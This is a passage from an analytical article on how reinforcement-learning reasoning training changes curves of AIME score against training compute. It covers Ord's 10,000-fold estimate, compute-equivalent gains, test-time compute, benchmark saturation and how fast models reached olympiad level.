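L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C_RL is the reinforcement-learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. At the same reinforcement-learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss scored higher. With more pretraining tokens, scores also rose faster as reinforcement-learning compute increased. The researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion mostly mathematical tokens.

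Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a given compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. R1-Zero's share was about 0.5%, which suggests that DeepSeek-AI could have used far more compute for reinforcement learning before extra compute would have helped more in pretraining. The exact percentages probably do not carry over from small chess models to large language models.

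### Ord's 10,000-fold estimate

Ord argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to use compute. By his estimate, matching the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He gets this from OpenAI's AIME plots:

1. Each of the two o1 plots covers a hundredfold range of compute. OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers on the axes, which confirms this.
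2. On the test-time plot, the score rises from about 20% to 80% across that range.
3. On the training plot, it rises only from about 33% to 66%, so the slope is roughly half as steep.
4. With half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold steps. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes four steps of training compute instead of two.

As a check, Ord uses the later chart that plots o1 and o3 on one curve, on which the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

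The estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the plots, because the slope enters as an exponent. If each tenfold increase adds b points, a 60-point gain takes a factor of

$$10^{60/b}$$

A slope of 16.5 points gives 4,300, and a slope of 14 gives 19,000. The shape of the curve matters too, since scores cannot pass 100% and gains shrink near the top. Measuring progress in the odds of a correct answer partly corrects for this. The two training plots then give four estimates of the factor needed to go from 20% to 80%:

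| Plot | Rise in score | Increase in compute | Factor, straight line in points | Factor, straight line in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 33% to 66% | 100-fold | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| o1 and o3 | 26% to 88% | 10,000-fold | 7,400 | 4,500 |

All four measurements are within a factor of about 2.5 of Ord's figure, so that figure is a fair summary of these plots. However, the measurements are not independent, because the second chart includes o1's training and every score comes from the AIME and one company.

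Ord looks for support in other tests by comparing how many tokens models need to reach the same score. o3 needed about a third as many as o1, which fits his rule that ten times the reinforcement learning raises scores as much as using three times the tokens. He finds a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 on software repair and science questions. But OpenAI has not said that GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. Ord infers that from the gap itself, so this comparison can't confirm the rule.

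OpenAI may also have used a different base model, better problems or better algorithms for o3, any of which would make the training curve look steeper than compute alone would. Longer answers may have had the same effect. R1-Zero wrote longer solutions as training progressed, and if o1 did too, part of the gain on its training plot came from test-time compute. Reinforcement learning may therefore scale even less well than Ord estimates.

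Better methods can reduce the compute needed for further gains. The precision fix in the ScaleRL study raised the performance ceiling by 9 points with almost no extra compute, and the old recipe could not have reached that ceiling with any amount of compute. Ord's factor describes OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025 rather than a fixed property of reinforcement learning.

### Why the next tenfold step costs more

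The price of a tenfold step depends on how large the stage already is. If reinforcement learning uses a share s of the pretraining compute, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10s}{1 + s}$$

For a model whose pretraining cost $100 million, this gives:

| Reinforcement learning before the step | Total compute multiplied by | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 | $9 million |
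| 10% | 1.8 | $90 million |
| 100% | 5.5 | $900 million |

Each step adds about the same number of points while the curve stays straight. The early gains took little compute because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing, and Ord expects further gains to require too much compute soon after reinforcement learning matches pretraining in size.

Whether a training step is worth its cost also depends on how heavily people use the model. By Ord's rule, a company could get the same gain by letting the model write three times as many tokens, which would triple its running costs. The training step is cheaper if lifetime running costs exceed about 4% of the training cost so far when starting from a 1% share, or 2.25 times that cost when starting from a 100% share. Ord writes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so even the more expensive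 step could be worthwhile for a very popular model if its scores can still rise.

Ord's most pessimistic figure is for matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He cites two earlier studies, one of them on board games, which suggest that test-time compute would have to grow about 1,000-fold to match such a jump. Reinforcement learning would need twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, which makes a millionfold increase. He calculates that starting from Grok 4's level, this would take five years of the world's electricity production. These are all rough estimates, and if the 1,000-fold figure is off by a factor of 10, the electricity figure is off by a factor of 100.

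Greater efficiency would make it cheaper to scale up reinforcement learning further. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, xAI made Grok 4's training six times as compute-efficient through better infrastructure and algorithms. If a developer starts with equal spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would raise the total cost to 5.5 times its previous level. With another sixfold efficiency gain in reinforcement learning, the total would rise to only about 1.3 times that level.

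## What the jumps do to curves of score against training compute

On a plot of exam score against training compute, an early reasoning model sits almost directly above the chat model that shares its base.

R1 scores 79.8% to V3's 39.2%, but on a chart of score against training compute it sits almost directly above V3. If every tenfold increase in compute covers 5 centimetres, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which added about 0.5% to the FLOP of V3's pretraining, moves the point 0.1 millimetres to the right. In GPU-hours, R1's added stages came to 5.5% of pretraining, which moves the point 1.2 millimetres.

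No ordinary scaling curve fits both points. A curve fitted to chat models runs far below R1, and one fitted to all models runs between the two groups and fits neither. The points are also close together on the compute axis. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold range of compute is 2.4 centimetres wide on the same chart.

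### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain turns the vertical jump into a horizontal distance, expressed as a multiple of pretraining compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the new technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute and the new technique.
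3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that the developer uses the compute as efficiently as possible, and the result applies only to one family of models.

Step 3 is the difficult one because usually nobody has trained the larger model, so Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

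To estimate C′ for o1, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models and read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score. It then divided that figure by its compute estimate for GPT-4o. The result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Across three tests and several pairs of models, including the two Claude Sonnets, Epoch AI's central estimate was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

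The figure of 9 does not come from the AIME or a similar test. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* describes the closest of the three tests, which has 45 problems in the AIME's format, written by students in an olympiad training programme. Epoch AI had no score on it for o1 at its high reasoning setting, so it could not calculate o1's gain on that test. The 9 may not carry over, because gains differ between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with its largest thinking budget was four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

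Epoch AI also warns that its method may underestimate the gain. Later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the fitted curve probably rises faster than it would from compute alone. On a steeper curve, it takes less extra compute to reach o1's score. If the gain is very large, C′ may also correspond to a model that nobody could train, because there is not enough text.

A factor of 10 is large but not unprecedented. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved scores on the tests they suited by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the added training typically took less than 1% of the original compute. Prompting a model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than ninefold increase on many tests. Epoch AI argues that reasoning training is a bigger advance because it helps on a wider range of tasks.

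### How the answer depends on the slope

The AIME scores are public, so the missing quantity is how steeply the pretraining curve rises. Suppose the score s follows a logistic curve:

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b\log_{10} C$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, measured in logits, and b is the number of logits gained per tenfold increase in compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a jump of Δ logits is then

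$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/b}$$

GPT-4o's score of 9.3% is −2.28 logits and o1's 74.4% is +1.07, so the jump is 3.34 logits. If the curve rises by 3.34 logits for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, o1's training raised the score as much as using 10 times the pretraining compute would have. If the curve rises by only 2 logits per tenfold increase, the equivalent is 47 times the pretraining compute.

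| Pair, AIME 2024 | Jump in logits | Gain if b = 3.34 | Gain if b = 2 | Gain if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 2.06 | 4 | 11 | 115 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 3.34 | 10 | 47 | 2,200 |
| V3 to R1 | 1.81 | 3.5 | 8 | 65 |
| V3-Base to R1-Zero | 2.95 | 8 | 30 | 890 |

The choice of "before" model matters almost as much as the slope. With b = 2, DeepSeek-AI's reasoning training was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 8 measured from V3's 39.2%, or 30 measured from the base model's 15.6%. Small differences in low starting scores also matter. OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-4o's score as 9.3% in its table but 12% in its text, and using 12% lowers o1's factor from 47 to 34.

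Testing every model in the same way removes some of this noise. The *AIME* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, uses the 60 questions from 2024 and 2025 and gives each model eight attempts at each question. V3 scores 27.5% and R1 scores 74.0%, a gain equivalent to 10 times the training compute at b = 2. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 11.9% and o1 scores 71.5%, equivalent to 29 times the compute at the same b.

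A large chat model gives a rough check on the slope itself. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presents GPT-4.5 as a scale-up of pretraining that does not think before it answers. It scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, a rise of 1.73 logits over GPT-4o. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was 1.93 times as large, so if GPT-4.5 took K times as much compute as GPT-4o, o1's gain was K to the power 1.93:

| GPT-4.5's compute relative to GPT-4o's | Implied slope b | o1's compute-equivalent gain |
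|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.6 | 8 |
| 5 times | 2.5 | 22 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 85 |
| 30 times | 1.2 | 710 |

OpenAI has not published K. The AI Futures Project's guess that GPT-4.5 is about five times as large as GPT-4o suggests a value of at least 5, unless OpenAI trained it on less text. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that compute grows about 100-fold with each whole GPT generation, so half a generation would be a factor of 10. Either value suggests a gain on the AIME of more than 20, which is above Epoch AI's central estimate but within its range. The true figure could be higher, because some of GPT-4.5's 27-point rise must have come from improvements in architecture and post-training.

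### A separate curve for reasoning models

Analysts who want to keep using plots of score against training compute have to adjust them, most simply by plotting a separate curve for reasoning models.

Epoch AI has done something similar with dates on the horizontal axis. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In late 2024, extending the steeper line would have produced much better forecasts than extending the old one.

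The steeper line does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because compute, data and algorithms were changing at the same time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. Either the method cannot date the acceleration precisely, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

A separate curve for reasoning models needs scores from earlier ones. There were none in September 2024, so the curve could not have forecast the first reasoning model, though it can forecast the next. It also groups Phi-4-reasoning, whose reinforcement learning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, with Grok 4, for which the figure was near 100%.

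Chat models and reasoning models have since become hard to tell apart. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scores 76.9% with thinking off, using about 1,300 tokens per question, while o1 scored 71.5% using about 11,100. A September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17,000 tokens per question in both modes, and scored 51.5% with thinking on and 49.8% with it off. Plotting the thinking-off scores on the chat-model curve would make pretraining look far more effective than it was.

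### A one-off shift

Another option is to keep the old curve and shift it left by a fixed factor. Epoch AI reasons this way about GPT-5, estimating that new post-training methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

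Treating reasoning training as a fixed shift in compute gives a quick forecast of what it would do for any chat model. If AIME scores rise by 2 logits for each tenfold increase in training compute, a tenfold shift adds 2 logits to every score. GPT-4o's 9.3% becomes 43%, very close to the 44.6% that o1-preview scored. But OpenAI published a score of 74.4% for the full o1 on the same day, so a shift fitted to o1-preview was already too small. A fixed shift suits a technique that developers adopt once, but OpenAI kept scaling up reasoning training and used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1.

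The shift also differs from test to test. Epoch AI compared pairs of models with and without reasoning training and found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of its tests. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, which involves identifying where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. The tenfold shift is therefore a rough average over the kinds of test developers tend to run, many of which have answers that are easy to check.

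### Total training compute on the axis

The horizontal axis could instead show total training compute, counting both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This is the right axis for questions about budgets or chips, but the early jumps still appear on it.

Epoch AI writes that most models used to have about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training compute, and that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. For such a model, tripling post-training compute raises the total by 2%, while tripling pretraining compute almost triples it. The first step adds at least as many points as the second but moves the model a much shorter distance along the compute axis, so total compute alone cannot predict the score.

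A model can score higher than one that used more training compute. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it performs better on many tasks. On a plot of score against training compute for those tasks, GPT-5 would appear above and to the left of GPT-4.5.

As reinforcement learning grows relative to pretraining, further increases in it start to noticeably raise total training compute, which makes the compute axis more informative. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that post-training would soon be large enough for this, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. If developers settle on a fairly stable ratio between the two stages, a curve of score against total compute could be useful again for later models.

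People would still disagree about which compute to count. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute for a larger model that wrote its training data. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on solutions from o3-mini, and V3 on solutions from an early version of R1. Leaving out the teacher model's compute makes the student look very efficient, but adding all of it to every student's total counts the same compute many times.

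### Test-time compute as a second axis

Since reasoning models also write longer answers, a fuller chart would have a second horizontal axis for test-time compute. The curve becomes a surface, and in its simplest form

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b\log_{10} C + c\log_{10} T$$

where T is the number of tokens per question and c is the number of logits gained each time the model writes ten times as many. Models with a thinking switch make it possible to estimate c, because C is the same in both modes. The Vals AI scores give:

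| Model | Thinking off | Tokens | Thinking on | Tokens | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.3% | 1,660 | 44.6% | 26,500 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 38.5% | 1,560 | 76.3% | 19,810 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.9% | 1,310 | 95.4% | 17,740 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 3,420 | 84.6% | 11,420 | 2.1 |

The value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is probably too low, since other evaluators measured about 60% with thinking. The other three values are close enough to each other to roughly predict the gain from more thinking. If Claude Opus 4.5 had the same c as Claude Sonnet 4, its score without thinking would imply a score of 94.6% with thinking, and it scored 95.4%.

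The surface works less well for comparing one model with the next. With thinking off, the three Claude models wrote between 1,300 and 1,700 tokens per question, but their scores ranged from 22% to 77%. Pretraining compute may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic has not published it. Better reinforcement learning, which the surface has no axis for, probably explains some too. The law that Shen and colleagues fitted to chess models does include reinforcement-learning compute, but they were able to train dozens of small models to estimate it. Few developers of large language models publish even one of the three quantities.

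Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each one. The value of c differs between models, although this simple form assumes it is the same for all of them. GPT-4o, for example, gained almost nothing from voting or repeated revision.

### What happens near 100%

All these methods stop working when models answer nearly every question. On the logistic curve, a score of 100% corresponds to infinite compute, and scores just below it give very unstable estimates. With b = 2, going from 15 to 16 correct answers out of 30 corresponds to multiplying compute by 1.17, while going from 28 to 29 corresponds to multiplying it by 2.3. Near the top, one careless slip or ambiguous question can therefore change the estimated gain more than a real improvement in the model would at lower scores.

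Top models now score at or near 100% on the AIME. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from the MathArena project as of 18 September 2026, with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% on AIME 2026. On AIME 2025, with tools such as Python allowed, OpenAI reports 99.5% for o4-mini, 98.7% for its small open model gpt-oss-20b and 97.9% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. The larger open model is clearly better on GPQA Diamond, by 80.1% to 71.5%, so AIME scores no longer rank the two correctly.

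Vals AI stopped running the AIME on new models because scores had saturated. On its final list, from April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is first with 98.1%, or nine wrong answers in 480 attempts. The top twelve models are within 2.7 points of each other, less than two questions out of 60. GPT-5.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 are one point apart on that list but eight points apart on Epoch AI's index, a gap equal to about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

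The MathArena team describes what it now uses instead in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which says that the competitions in its original collection became saturated within a year. The harder tests include:

- Apex, a set of 12 problems from 2025 contests, chosen in August 2025 because none of the models tested could solve them. By September 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.3%.
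- The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. GPT-5.5 scored 98%.
- ArXivMath, a set of questions with short answers taken from new research papers. In the June 2026 edition, GPT-5.5 scored 83.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.0%.
- ArXivLean, a set of research results to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Models cannot yet do this reliably.

ArXivMath separates two models that tie at 100% on the AIME. Yang and colleagues built an even harder benchmark, with 398 theorems to prove from 2026 papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in their comparison of models, at 23.6%. A theorem counted as solved if an automatic judge accepted any of five attempts, each of which allowed ten rounds of criticism and revision.

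Switching to a harder test does not extend the old curve. Older models score near zero on it, and logits are as unstable at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can link the tests. In its usual form, it gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty d, and assumes that the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-d)}}$$

where k measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one fix the distance between the two difficulties. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses a method of this kind to fill in results for models that the team did not run on every test, and its inspiration was Epoch AI's index.

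A linked scale has no ceiling as long as someone keeps adding harder tests. Epoch AI finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years, so new ones have to be added regularly. However, the linked scale no longer measures school mathematics in particular. From V3 to R1, the AIME 2024 score doubled, but the index rose only from 133.1 to 139.7, because it also covers tests on which reasoning training helped less.

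### How fast models passed through the human range

The average entrant solved 37.8% of AIME 2024. Students must do much better to qualify for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which selects them by an index equal to the AMC 12 score plus ten times the AIME score. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the cutoff as 251.5 for the exams it used. The AMC 12 is worth at most 150 points, so even a student with a perfect AMC 12 score needed 11 of the 15 AIME questions.

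| Model | Released | Index (cutoff 251.5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 104.0 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 261.0 |
| V3 | 26 December 2024 | 131.3 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 256.7 |

V3 probably scored below the average AIME entrant, even though the human average in the same comparison, 123.7, puts it slightly ahead. That figure adds the mean AMC 12 score of everyone who took the exam, 61.7, to the mean AIME score of the small group who went on to take the AIME. Those entrants must have scored much higher than 61.7 on the AMC 12. On the 2025 AIME alone, V3 averaged 3.3 correct answers, compared with 6.2 for the entrants.

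OpenAI's released models therefore went from well below the average entrant to olympiad level in seven months, or four if measured to the September announcement, when OpenAI reported 74.4% for o1 on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-AI released V3 and R1 25 days apart, though the work took longer, because an early R1 existed before V3 was finished. By 31 January 2025, OpenAI had released o3-mini, which scored 86.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants.

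Before that, progress had been slow. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4o scored only 2.6 points higher than the original GPT-4, released 14 months earlier, and that gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Seven months after GPT-4o, o1 scored 13.9 points higher.

Someone forecasting from pretraining alone in May 2024 would have expected a score of 11 out of 15 to take much longer. Getting there from GPT-4o's 9.3% takes a gain of 3.29 logits, which requires 44 times as much compute at 2 logits per tenfold increase. The forecast date is the end of 2026 if compute grows 4.4-fold a year, the long-run rate that Epoch AI measured. The steeper slope of 3.34 gives November 2025, and the slope of 1.73, which assumes that GPT-4.5 used a tenfold increase in compute, gives spring 2027. Even the earliest of these dates is more than a year after OpenAI announced o1.

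The forecast would have been fairly accurate for chat models. It puts a chat model at the entrants' average in autumn 2025, and GPT-4.5 got within about a point of that average in February of that year. The mistake was to assume that pretraining would remain the main way to raise the score.

The same forecaster would also have overestimated the cost, and so misjudged who could pay it. With b = 2, raising V3's score to R1's by pretraining alone would have required a run about eight times as large, costing about $43 million at DeepSeek-AI's assumed rental price. The stages DeepSeek-AI added cost $294,000. Davidson and colleagues had pointed out in 2023 that cheap improvements after pretraining would let many more organisations advance the abilities of leading models, but their survey provided no way to predict when the next large improvement would come.
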